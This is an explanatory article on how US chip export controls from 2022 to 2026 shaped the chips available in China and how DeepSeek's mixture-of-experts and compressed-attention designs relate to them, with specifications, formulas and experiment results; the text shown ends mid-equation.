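# How US Chip Export Controls Affected the Design of Chinese AI Models

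## The rules, their aims and the chips they allowed

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence to sell certain processors, and the equipment for making them, to buyers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022 and has revised them several times since. They mainly affect Nvidia, the Californian company whose chips most AI developers use. Chinese developers continued to build large AI models. The best known of these developers, a Hangzhou laboratory called DeepSeek that is owned by a hedge fund, published several models in 2024 and 2025 whose designs save computing power and memory. Many commentators say the export controls pushed Chinese engineers toward such designs.

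The controls have limited different properties of chips over time. At first, a chip could go to China if its links to other chips were slow enough. A year later, the rules instead limited how much arithmetic a chip could do, in total and per square millimetre, and later they also covered memory. Each of these properties matters to a different part of the computation a language model performs, a language model being the kind of AI system that reads and writes text.

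### How a language model is trained and run

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and almost all of the computation consists of multiplying these numbers by others stored in very large tables and adding the results. The numbers in the tables are the model's parameters, and a large model has tens or hundreds of billions of them.

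Training sets the model's parameters. The model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous body of text. The training program measures the error, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced it, and makes those changes. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One Nvidia H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed would take about 500 years to do this, while 2,000 of them would take about three months.

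Running the finished model, called inference, takes only about two operations per parameter per token. But the model generates tokens one at a time, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of several dozen layers with two parts to each layer. The first part is attention, through which a token draws on the tokens before it. For every token the layer computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query *q* with the key *kᵢ* of each earlier token *i* and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

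weight of token *i* = exp(*q*·*kᵢ* / √*d*) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the tokens)

Here *d* is the length of the lists. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight, so the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most. A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of computing them again. In a model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, where each key and each value has 128 numbers of two bytes, every token adds 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes to the cache, or about 2.6 megabytes. A text of 100,000 tokens needs about 260 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold, and the model's parameters need further memory.

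The second part of each layer, the feed-forward network, processes each token separately and contains most of the parameters. In an ordinary model, every token passes through all of it. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model instead has many smaller networks, called experts, and a small routing network that picks a few of them for each token. The parameters a token uses are called active parameters, and they are often a small fraction of the total. This reduces the arithmetic, but all the experts must still be stored because another token may need any of them. When the experts are on different chips, the tokens' data has to be sent between chips.

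### What a chip has to provide

Processing power is the number of arithmetic operations a chip can do in a second. It depends on how many bits each number has, because a chip can usually multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The US rules therefore use a score, now called total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. Most AI chips get the same score in either format.

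A chip's memory is measured by how much it can hold and how fast the chip can read it. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. Inference speed depends heavily on reading speed. A model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, and the chip has to read every parameter to produce one token. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes about 29 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.14 milliseconds. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that one reading of the parameters yields a token for each user. Each conversation has its own KV cache, so the chip still has to read those separately.

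Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Large models do not fit on one chip, and a single chip could not train them in a lifetime, so the work is split across many chips. These chips have to exchange partial results, parameter changes and, in a mixture-of-experts model, tokens routed to experts. Slow links leave the processors idle until the data arrives.

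The four Nvidia chips that matter most here differ on these points. The H100 is the full version, the H800 and H20 are versions for China, and the H200 is a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP score | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
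| H20 | 148 trillion | about 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 989 trillion | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

The figures for the H100 and H200 come from Nvidia and describe the versions used in its eight-chip servers. The figures for the H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, are the commonly cited specifications. The H800 is an H100 with less than half the link speed. The H20 has the same link speed as the H100 and better memory, but about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power.

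### What officials said the controls were for

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October rule, opens with the military case for the controls. The bureau said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, improve its autonomous systems, run the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own population. It wanted to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and China's ability to develop AI for such purposes. It applied the controls to all of China, not just the army and its suppliers, citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. The bureau argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods serve a military use. It would review most licence applications under a presumption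 of denial, meaning that applicants should expect a refusal.

Other officials described a broader aim. In a speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He said it must now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. A Chinese company could hinder that goal by narrowing the gap between the two countries' industries, even if it had no military customers.

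In October 2023, the bureau revised its rule to address AI models directly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) singled out "large dual-use AI foundation models" as a concern because they could help with weapons design and military decisions, and it said the new thresholds were meant to cover chips for AI training. It also described the bureau's approach as "calibrated" to avoid undercutting American technological leadership or interfering unduly with commercial trade. In the press release, BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), then Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo likewise promised a clear focus on military applications and as little unintended effect on trade as possible.

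The bureau set thresholds instead of blocking every AI chip because it wanted to limit the harm to trade. Companies could go on selling chips that fell below the thresholds. None of these statements mentioned how Chinese engineers designed their models.

### October 2022: processing power and link speed together

The first rule applied to chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all connections except those to memory, and score 4,800 or more for processing power. BIS gave the example that a chip reaches this score with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip since 2020, scored 4,992 and had links of 600 gigabytes per second. The thresholds are so close to these values that BIS evidently based them on the A100.

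The rule also covered chips made outside the United States. Nvidia has its chips manufactured in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule is the bureau's basis for claiming authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or tools. It also stops a Chinese designer from ordering an equivalent chip from a foreign factory. Separate provisions covered the machines for making advanced chips inside China.

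The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia reduced the link speed and left the processing power alone. Its A800, released in November 2022, was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the H800, the equivalent version of the H100, with a processing score more than three times the threshold.

Officials had not expected this, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Its government sources said they knew the rule would block the A100 and the upcoming H100, and assumed Chinese customers would have to make do with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. They had considered that Nvidia might design a new chip to fall below one of the two thresholds, but developing a new AI chip normally takes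 several years, so they saw no immediate problem.

Officials did not know about a routine part of chip manufacture. Advanced chips come off the production line with defects, so designers include spare components and tiny electrical fuses. By blowing a fuse after manufacture, the maker can switch off a faulty part and still sell the chip at somewhat lower performance. Industry sources confirmed to CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to bring their link speed below the threshold, and sold the result as the A800. The H800 needed a small redesign. Officials had counted on a delay of several years, but for the first chip it was about a month.

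This account comes from people the report does not name, and officials have an interest in presenting a gap in their rule as a technical surprise. But the outcome is not in doubt, because BIS itself wrote in 2023 that it had learned of further chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it had restricted. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, and BIS did not correct the rule until ten months later. Nvidia's reported sales to China exceeded 9 billion dollars in the year to the end of October 2023, including sales of chips with little use in AI. According to reporting by the technology publication The Information, which CSIS cites, the A800 and H800 were close enough to the originals that hardly anyone smuggled the restricted chips on a large scale. The slower links still caused some delay in large training runs,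 and DeepSeek's engineers put a good deal of work into limiting its effect.

### October 2023: processing power, alone and per square millimetre

The bureau dropped link speed as a criterion when it revised the rules in October 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this criterion. A score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a data-centre chip, whatever its link speed, and this test alone would have caught the H800.

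Buyers could still have evaded a limit on individual chips by buying a larger number of smaller ones. To prevent this, the bureau added a second test, performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more falls under the rule if its score reaches 1,600. *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls*, a 2023 analysis by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, notes that the density threshold is just below the A100's 6.04, so the A100 was again the reference point. Administration officials said the new threshold would cover the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

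Below this, the bureau created a second tier for somewhat weaker chips. Exporters could ship these to China after notifying the government, unless it decided within 25 days to require a licence. The tier started at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The bureau exempted chips for consumer products such as gaming cards, but exporters still had to notify the government when shipping the strongest ones.

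The H20 falls just under these limits. Its score is about 2,370, one or two per cent below the 2,400 line. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, like the H100's, which gives a density of 2.9, about a tenth below the density line. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without even giving notice.

The rules no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia could restore it in full, and they did not yet cover memory, so the H20 could have more than the H100. The H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its own memory, while the H20 can do about 37. This makes the H20 a poor substitute for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck, but a rather good one for producing text token by token. On long texts, where the KV cache dominates, it can match or outperform the H100. Within a year and a half, the chip Nvidia could legally sell to China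 had gone from strong arithmetic and weak links to weak arithmetic, strong links and ample memory, so a model designed for the first would not necessarily suit the second.

### December 2024 and 2025: memory, and the H20

On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added high-bandwidth memory itself to the controls. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models need its capacity and speed. Exporters had until the end of that month to comply. The controls apply to memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, a limit low enough to cover every type then in production.

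This measure applied to memory sold separately. It affected Chinese chip designers, especially Huawei, that had bought their memory abroad, mostly from South Korea. It did not affect the H20, because Nvidia mounts that chip's memory beside the processor before sale. For a few months, then, Chinese companies could import this kind of memory as part of an Nvidia product but could not import the memory stacks on their own.

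The government closed this route in April 2025 and reopened it in the summer, although the H20 itself had not changed. On 9 April it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. It cited the risk that such chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia said it expected a charge of up to 5.5 billion dollars for stock and commitments it could no longer use. In July the company said that the government had assured it of licences, and in August the Trump administration confirmed an arrangement for Nvidia to hand over 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

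### January 2026: the H200

A rule in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 15 January, loosened the controls much further. It moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. The review covers chips with a processing score below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, though its processing score is nearly seven times the H20's. The rule also names AMD's competing MI325X, whose processing score of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

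Case-by-case review does not guarantee a licence, and the conditions are heavy. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from American customers, and that the total processing power of the chips it ships to China will not exceed half that of the same product it has shipped within the United States. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. The buyer must describe its physical security and its checks on customers, keep out military users, and, if it rents out computing power, disclose which clients from China and several other countries will use the chips remotely. The bureau expected about a hundred additional licence applications a year. The number of H200s that reach Chinese developers also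 depends on Beijing, which has set its own limits on purchases from Nvidia.

The bureau's stated aim had also shifted. In 2022 it had spoken almost entirely of what China must not obtain, but it justified the change by the need to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Some of the conditions now protect the supply of chips to American customers, and others guard against military use and unauthorised remote access.

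### November 2026: rented computing power

All the rules so far restricted chips by where they were going or which company received them. A Chinese developer could still rent time on restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, because the chips belonged to someone else and stayed there. One commenter on the 2022 rule had described this gap. BIS replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do, but it took three more years to act.

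In mid-November, BIS (2026) announced a rule that it says was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule limits the computing power that a client can use. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million points of total processing performance to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the scores in the table above give nearly the same result. This number of chips is little more than a third of the 2,048 H800s on which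 DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024.

According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, the rule also covers middlemen, meaning customers of a data centre who train models for a Chinese company or supply models to it, and a supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use if its data-centre customer refuses to give information about its clients. Chips already in place can come under the rule when their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. The bureau will review applications case by case, so renting above the threshold remains possible with permission.

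The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work. This suits controlling training, where thousands of chips must constantly exchange data and a developer gains little from having 500 chips at each of several separate sites. Inference is easier to split up because separate sites can answer separate users. It is not yet clear how strictly the bureau will treat a Chinese client with many smaller, unconnected contracts.

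The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau regards as likely places for diversion to China. American companies that report on their shipments are exempt. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), operators who already provide Chinese clients with more computing power than the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

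## Fine-grained mixture-of-experts

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with many small experts in each layer. DeepSeek's researchers published this fine-grained version in January 2024, fifteen months after the first export rule. The mixture-of-experts method is much older, and Google did most of its early development.

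### One layer, step by step

Each expert in a mixture-of-experts layer multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by a table of parameters to produce a new list, called the hidden layer. It sets the negative numbers in the hidden layer to zero (newer models use a smoother rule), then multiplies the result by a second table to produce a list of the original length. An expert with a longer hidden layer has more parameters and does more arithmetic.

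The router, the small network that picks the experts, has a short list of parameters *eᵢ* for each expert *i*. When a token comes out of attention as the list *u*, the router gives every expert a score:

*sᵢ* = exp(*u*·*eᵢ*) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all the experts)

The scores add up to one. The router picks the *K* experts with the highest scores and sends the token only to those. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its score, adds the results together, and adds the original list:

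output = *u* + Σ *gᵢ* × FFN*ᵢ*(*u*), where *gᵢ* = *sᵢ* for the chosen experts and 0 for the rest

FFN*ᵢ*(*u*) is the output of expert *i*. Suppose four experts score 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and *K* is 2. The output is *u* + 0.5 × FFN₁(*u*) + 0.3 × FFN₂(*u*), and the chip does not compute the other two experts' outputs. Some models, including V3, first rescale the chosen scores so they add up to one. Because the scores multiply the experts' outputs, the training program can calculate how a small change to the router would change the prediction error, so it can train the router along with the rest of the model.

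### The method before DeepSeek

Researchers first proposed mixtures of experts in 1991. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google turned the idea into a layer that could go inside a large language model. They used a type of network that transformers have since replaced. In one experiment, they increased the number of experts to 4,096 but kept only four active at a time, so the arithmetic per word stayed roughly constant. The largest model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, was 24 per cent lower than that of ordinary models using the same amount of arithmetic.

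*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020), also from Google, put the mixture-of-experts layer into a transformer. It replaced every second feed-forward network with a set of experts and sent each token to at most two of them. The resulting translation model had 600 billion parameters and took four days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's own AI chips. An ordinary transformer with 2.3 billion parameters took six weeks on the same number of cores and translated less well.

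A year later, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert. The paper's largest model had 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts per layer, and it reached a given accuracy four times faster than Google's best ordinary model of the same family. According to the paper, few developers used such models because the models were complicated, difficult to train, and required a lot of communication between chips.

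The French company Mistral then released an open-weight model of this kind, described in *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024). Each layer has eight experts, each the size of a normal feed-forward network, and the router picks two. The model has 47 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. On most tests it equalled or beat Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, all of them active. The experts specialised little, if at all, by subject. Texts on biology and philosophy went to the same experts in nearly the same proportions, although the indentation in computer code always went to the same ones.

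The three Google papers came out before October 2022, and no US rule limited the chips that Google or Mistral could buy. Developers with unrestricted access to chips were already using mixture-of-experts to get more out of their processing power, so the export controls could explain, at most, DeepSeek's changes to the method.

### Smaller experts and shared experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (Dai, Deng et al., 2024) argues that earlier designs wasted parameters in two ways. With only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives tokens on many unrelated subjects and has to fit knowledge of them all into the same parameters. Several experts also learn the same things, because nearly every token needs some common knowledge.

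To address the first problem, they split each expert into *m* smaller ones by cutting its hidden layer to 1/*m* of its length, and the router picks *m* times as many. The total number of parameters and the arithmetic per token stay the same, but there are many more ways to combine experts. With 16 experts and 2 chosen, there are 16 × 15 ÷ 2 = 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the router chooses 8 out of 64, and there are 4,426,165,368 possible combinations. The extra combinations let the router match the experts to a token more closely, but a model will not make good use of billions of them, so the count alone is a poor measure of quality.

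For the second problem they set aside a few experts that process every token, whatever the router chooses. These shared experts can hold the common knowledge, which leaves the others free to specialise. The formula gets one more term:

output = *u* + Σ FFN*ᵢ*(*u*) over the shared experts + Σ *gᵢ* × FFN*ᵢ*(*u*) over the chosen experts

The router picks one fewer expert for each shared expert, which keeps the amount of computation constant. In the example, with one shared expert, the router chooses 7 of the remaining 63, which allows about 553 million combinations.

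Much of this had precedents. Google's 2017 models already had thousands of experts, and Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of the shared expert to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and others, which introduced it for engineering reasons. DeepSeek's contribution was to split experts into smaller ones and use more of them at a time without changing the amount of computation, to combine this with shared experts, and to test the result against older designs under equal conditions. Later in 2024, its researchers added a new way of balancing the load among experts.

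### What the experiments found

Dai and colleagues first trained small models with about 2 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, using the same settings. The table gives each model's loss, a measure of prediction error on a large collection of texts, and its score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. "Dense" means an ordinary model without a router.

| Design | Experts used per token | Operations per 2,000 tokens | Loss (lower is better) | TriviaQA |
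|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, small | no router | 2.9 trillion | 2.060 | 4.9% |
| Switch Transformer | 1 of 16 | 2.9 trillion | 1.881 | 8.9% |
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 trillion | 1.867 | 10.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared, 7 of 63 | 4.3 trillion | 1.808 | 16.6% |
| GShard, experts 1.5 times larger | 2 of 16 | 5.8 trillion | 1.808 | 15.7% |
| Dense, 16 times the feed-forward size | all 16 | 24.6 trillion | 1.806 | 16.5% |

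GShard needed experts one and a half times as large to match DeepSeekMoE's loss. The last row shows a model in which every token uses all the feed-forward parameters, so its loss is roughly the best that any router could achieve with the same number of parameters. DeepSeekMoE came within 0.002 of that loss with about a sixth of the arithmetic.

The team then tested the two changes separately. Adding one shared expert to GShard improved the results on most tests. Splitting each expert into two, and then four, smaller ones improved overall performance each time. Using one, two or four shared experts made little difference, with losses of 1.808, 1.806 and 1.811. A version trained with only half the active expert parameters still beat GShard.

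In another test, the researchers switched off the shared expert in a finished model and let the router pick one more of the others, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414. That model had learned to rely on its shared expert, so the increase does not show how a model trained without one would perform. The GShard comparison is better evidence of that, and it supports a smaller benefit.

The larger comparison was between a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active, and DeepSeek's own dense model with 7 billion. Both were trained on the same 2 trillion tokens, but the mixture-of-experts model needed 40 per cent of the arithmetic. It did better on TriviaQA (64.8 against 59.7 per cent) but worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (45.0 against 48.2), and on two similar Chinese exams. Dai and colleagues attributed the lower exam scores to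 its smaller number of attention parameters, 0.5 billion against the dense model's 2.5 billion. If they are right, the weakness comes from how this model divided its parameters and not from the use of experts.

A first trial with 145 billion parameters showed the same pattern. After training on 245 billion tokens, the model had a lower loss than a dense model with 67 billion parameters (1.876 against 1.905) and used 28.5 per cent as much arithmetic, but was again behind on MMLU. A GShard model of about the same size, which used the older kind of mixture-of-experts, had a higher loss than the dense model, at 1.961. DeepSeek ran all these comparisons itself, including those of its rivals' designs, and the largest was a short trial.

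### How few parameters a token uses

DeepSeek has since made its models much larger while using a smaller fraction of each model for each token. The latest figures are for the V4 models, which DeepSeek (2026) released as a preview.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% |
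| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |

Training V3 on its 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed about 6 × 10²⁵, or 18 times as many. V4-Pro has well over twice as many parameters as V3 but needs about a third more arithmetic per token.

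An inactive parameter still contributes less to a model's performance than an active one. Fedus and colleagues compared two models that predicted text about equally well. The one with 1.6 trillion parameters did slightly worse on a reading test than the other, which had a quarter of the parameters but used about ten times the arithmetic per token. The method also doesn't save memory. V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so it takes at least nine H800s just to hold them.

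### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without a balancing mechanism, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that this imbalance reinforces itself, because an expert that gets more tokens learns faster, so the router picks it even more often. The neglected experts learn little, and their parameters are wasted. When the experts are on different chips, the chips with less work also have to wait for the busiest one.

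Google's researchers dealt with this in two ways. In GShard, each expert could take only a certain number of tokens, and a token whose chosen experts were both full skipped the layer. They also added an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that the training program tries to reduce along with the prediction error. In the form DeepSeek used in its first mixture-of-experts models, it is:

penalty = *α* × Σ *fᵢPᵢ*

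Here *fᵢ* is the number of tokens expert *i* received divided by its fair share, *Pᵢ* is its average score, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Training can lower the penalty by lowering the scores of the busiest experts.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) points out that if all the average scores are equal, this formula gives the same penalty however unevenly the tokens are distributed. It concludes that the penalty then stops pushing towards balance. That conclusion seems too strong, because training responds to how the penalty would change if the scores changed, and lowering an overloaded expert's score still reduces the penalty.

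More seriously, the penalty changes the model for reasons unrelated to predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested different penalty strengths in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. With a weak penalty, the router sent most tokens to a few experts, and with a strong one, the model's predictions got worse. Developers who use the penalty still face this trade-off, according to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026).

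Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, replaced the penalty with a bias for each expert, a number that starts at zero. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when picking the top *K*. After each batch of training text, the program lowers the bias by 0.001 for every expert that received more tokens than average and raises it by 0.001 for the others. The bias affects only the choice of experts, while the original score still determines the weight of each expert's output. In the example with four experts, a bias of −0.2 would lower the second expert's score from 0.3 to 0.1, so the third would take its place, with its own weight of 0.15.

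The correction always uses the previous batch. Using the current text would let later tokens influence how the model handles earlier ones, which could reveal information about the tokens it is supposed to predict. An older method, in which each expert chooses its tokens, balances the load perfectly but has this flaw.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72 per cent more than its fair share under the penalty and 4 per cent more under the new method. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 52 and 4 per cent. Predictions improved only slightly, with perplexity falling from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one. The main gain is therefore in speed, because chips spend less time waiting for one another.

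DeepSeek used the method in V3, which is more than two hundred times the size of the largest model in these tests. V3 still uses a very weak penalty to stop the router from overloading a few experts within a single text, and so does V4. Huawei later used a stricter solution, which groups the experts by chip.

### More traffic between chips

Splitting the experts doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, but it increases the data the chips have to exchange, because more experts receive each token's numbers and send back a result. In a model with Mixtral's dimensions (32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token), each token causes about 1 megabyte of traffic if both chosen experts are always on other chips. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight, this rises to about 4 megabytes. These are upper limits, because two chosen experts may be on the same chip and a shared expert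 can have a copy on every chip.

Shazeer and colleagues worked out in 2017 that the arithmetic an expert does for each number it sends or receives is proportional to the size of its hidden layer. An expert a quarter of the size therefore does a quarter of the arithmetic for the same amount of data sent and received. They recommended larger hidden layers to keep the chips busy, whereas DeepSeek made them smaller.

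If each number takes two bytes, an expert of the simple kind described above does about one operation per byte of traffic for each number in its hidden layer. An H100 can do about 1,100 operations in the time its links take to move one byte. The H800 has the same processing power but slower links, so it can do about 2,500. An expert with a hidden layer of 2,000 numbers could therefore keep an H100 busy but not an H800. These figures are only a rough guide, because real chips run below their top speeds, attention adds work that can fill some of the gaps, and connections between servers are slower still.

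Fine-grained experts save processing power, which the H800 retained in full, but use more interconnect bandwidth, which the 2022 rule had cut, so they would be an odd response to that limit. They make more sense for a developer that has too few chips overall or wants to spend less. The design suits the H20 much better, since that chip can do only about 160 operations for each byte its links can move. But Nvidia made the H20 to comply with the 2023 thresholds, and Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on A100s and H800s.

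They also ran them in ways that largely avoided the problem. Each 2-billion-parameter model fitted on one chip, the 16-billion-parameter model kept each layer's experts together, and the 145-billion-parameter trial spread them over only four chips. V3 was too large for this, so DeepSeek's engineers had to spread its experts over many servers. They limited how many servers a token could reach and scheduled most of the transfers to run during other computation.

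## Compressed and sparse attention

Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic in a model's feed-forward networks but not the size of its KV cache. DeepSeek has redesigned attention four times since 2024, either to shrink the cache or to read less of it. Its first large model, with 67 billion parameters, stored about 389 kilobytes per token, while V4.1-Flash, which went into service in September 2026, stores 890 bytes.

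### Why the cache fills a chip's memory

The KV cache stores a key and a value for every token in every layer and head, so its size doubles when the text doubles in length. In the earlier example of a model with 80 layers and 64 heads, it takes 2.6 megabytes per token. At about 53,000 tokens, the cache for a single text uses as much memory as 70 billion two-byte parameters. Every conversation also needs its own cache, whereas all users share one copy of the parameters.

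The chip also has to read the whole cache for every new token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on fitting models to hardware, explains that the cache saves arithmetic but makes memory the bottleneck. In attention, the chip multiplies each cached number by one number from the query, so it does only about one operation for each byte it reads. An H100 could do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

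Zhao and colleagues also cite an estimate that language models' memory needs grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year, while the capacity of high-speed memory grows by less than 50 per cent. Adding chips helps, but they argue that reducing the model's memory use is still worthwhile.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention in 2019. Each head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one key and one value per token. This reduces the example model's cache from 2.6 megabytes to 41 kilobytes per token. But sharing also gives the heads less varied information to draw on, so the model's predictions get worse.

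In 2023, other Google researchers published a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares a key and a value. With 64 heads in eight groups, the example model needs 328 kilobytes per token, the same figure that Zhao and colleagues give for Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They give 516 kilobytes for Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, which also uses grouped-query attention. According to Wang and Kantarcioglu, neither method performs as well as standard attention.

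DeepSeek used grouped-query attention in its 67-billion-parameter model, which has 95 layers and eight groups of heads. In each layer, each group stores a key and a value of 128 two-byte numbers, so the cache takes 2 × 95 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 389,120 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens would need about 50 gigabytes, so the design would not have suited long texts. DeepSeek built the model for much shorter ones.

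Zhao and colleagues mention two other remedies. A model can keep only the most recent tokens in the cache, which weakens its reasoning over long texts, or it can store each number in fewer bits. DeepSeek later adopted both as parts of larger designs.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 and kept it in V3. With standard attention, V3 would have to store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each of its 128 heads, or 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. But the model computes all of these from *h*, the list of about 7,000 numbers that represents the token, so they are highly redundant. MLA stores a much shorter list from which the model can recover the keys and values.

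The model first multiplies *h* by a table of parameters *D*, which reduces it to 512 numbers. This step is the down-projection:

*c* = *D* × *h*

Every head *i* then has two tables of its own, *Kᵢ* and *Vᵢ*, which turn *c* back into a full key and value. This is the up-projection:

*kᵢ* = *Kᵢ* × *c*

*vᵢ* = *Vᵢ* × *c*

The model caches only *c*. Training adjusts all the tables together, so *c* comes to hold the information most useful to the heads.

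Rebuilding the keys and values of every earlier token at each step would take far too much arithmetic. The model can avoid this by changing the order of multiplication. To score an earlier token, a head multiplies its query *qᵢ* with that token's key, and

*qᵢ* · (*Kᵢ* × *c*) = (*Kᵢ*ᵀ × *qᵢ*) · *c*

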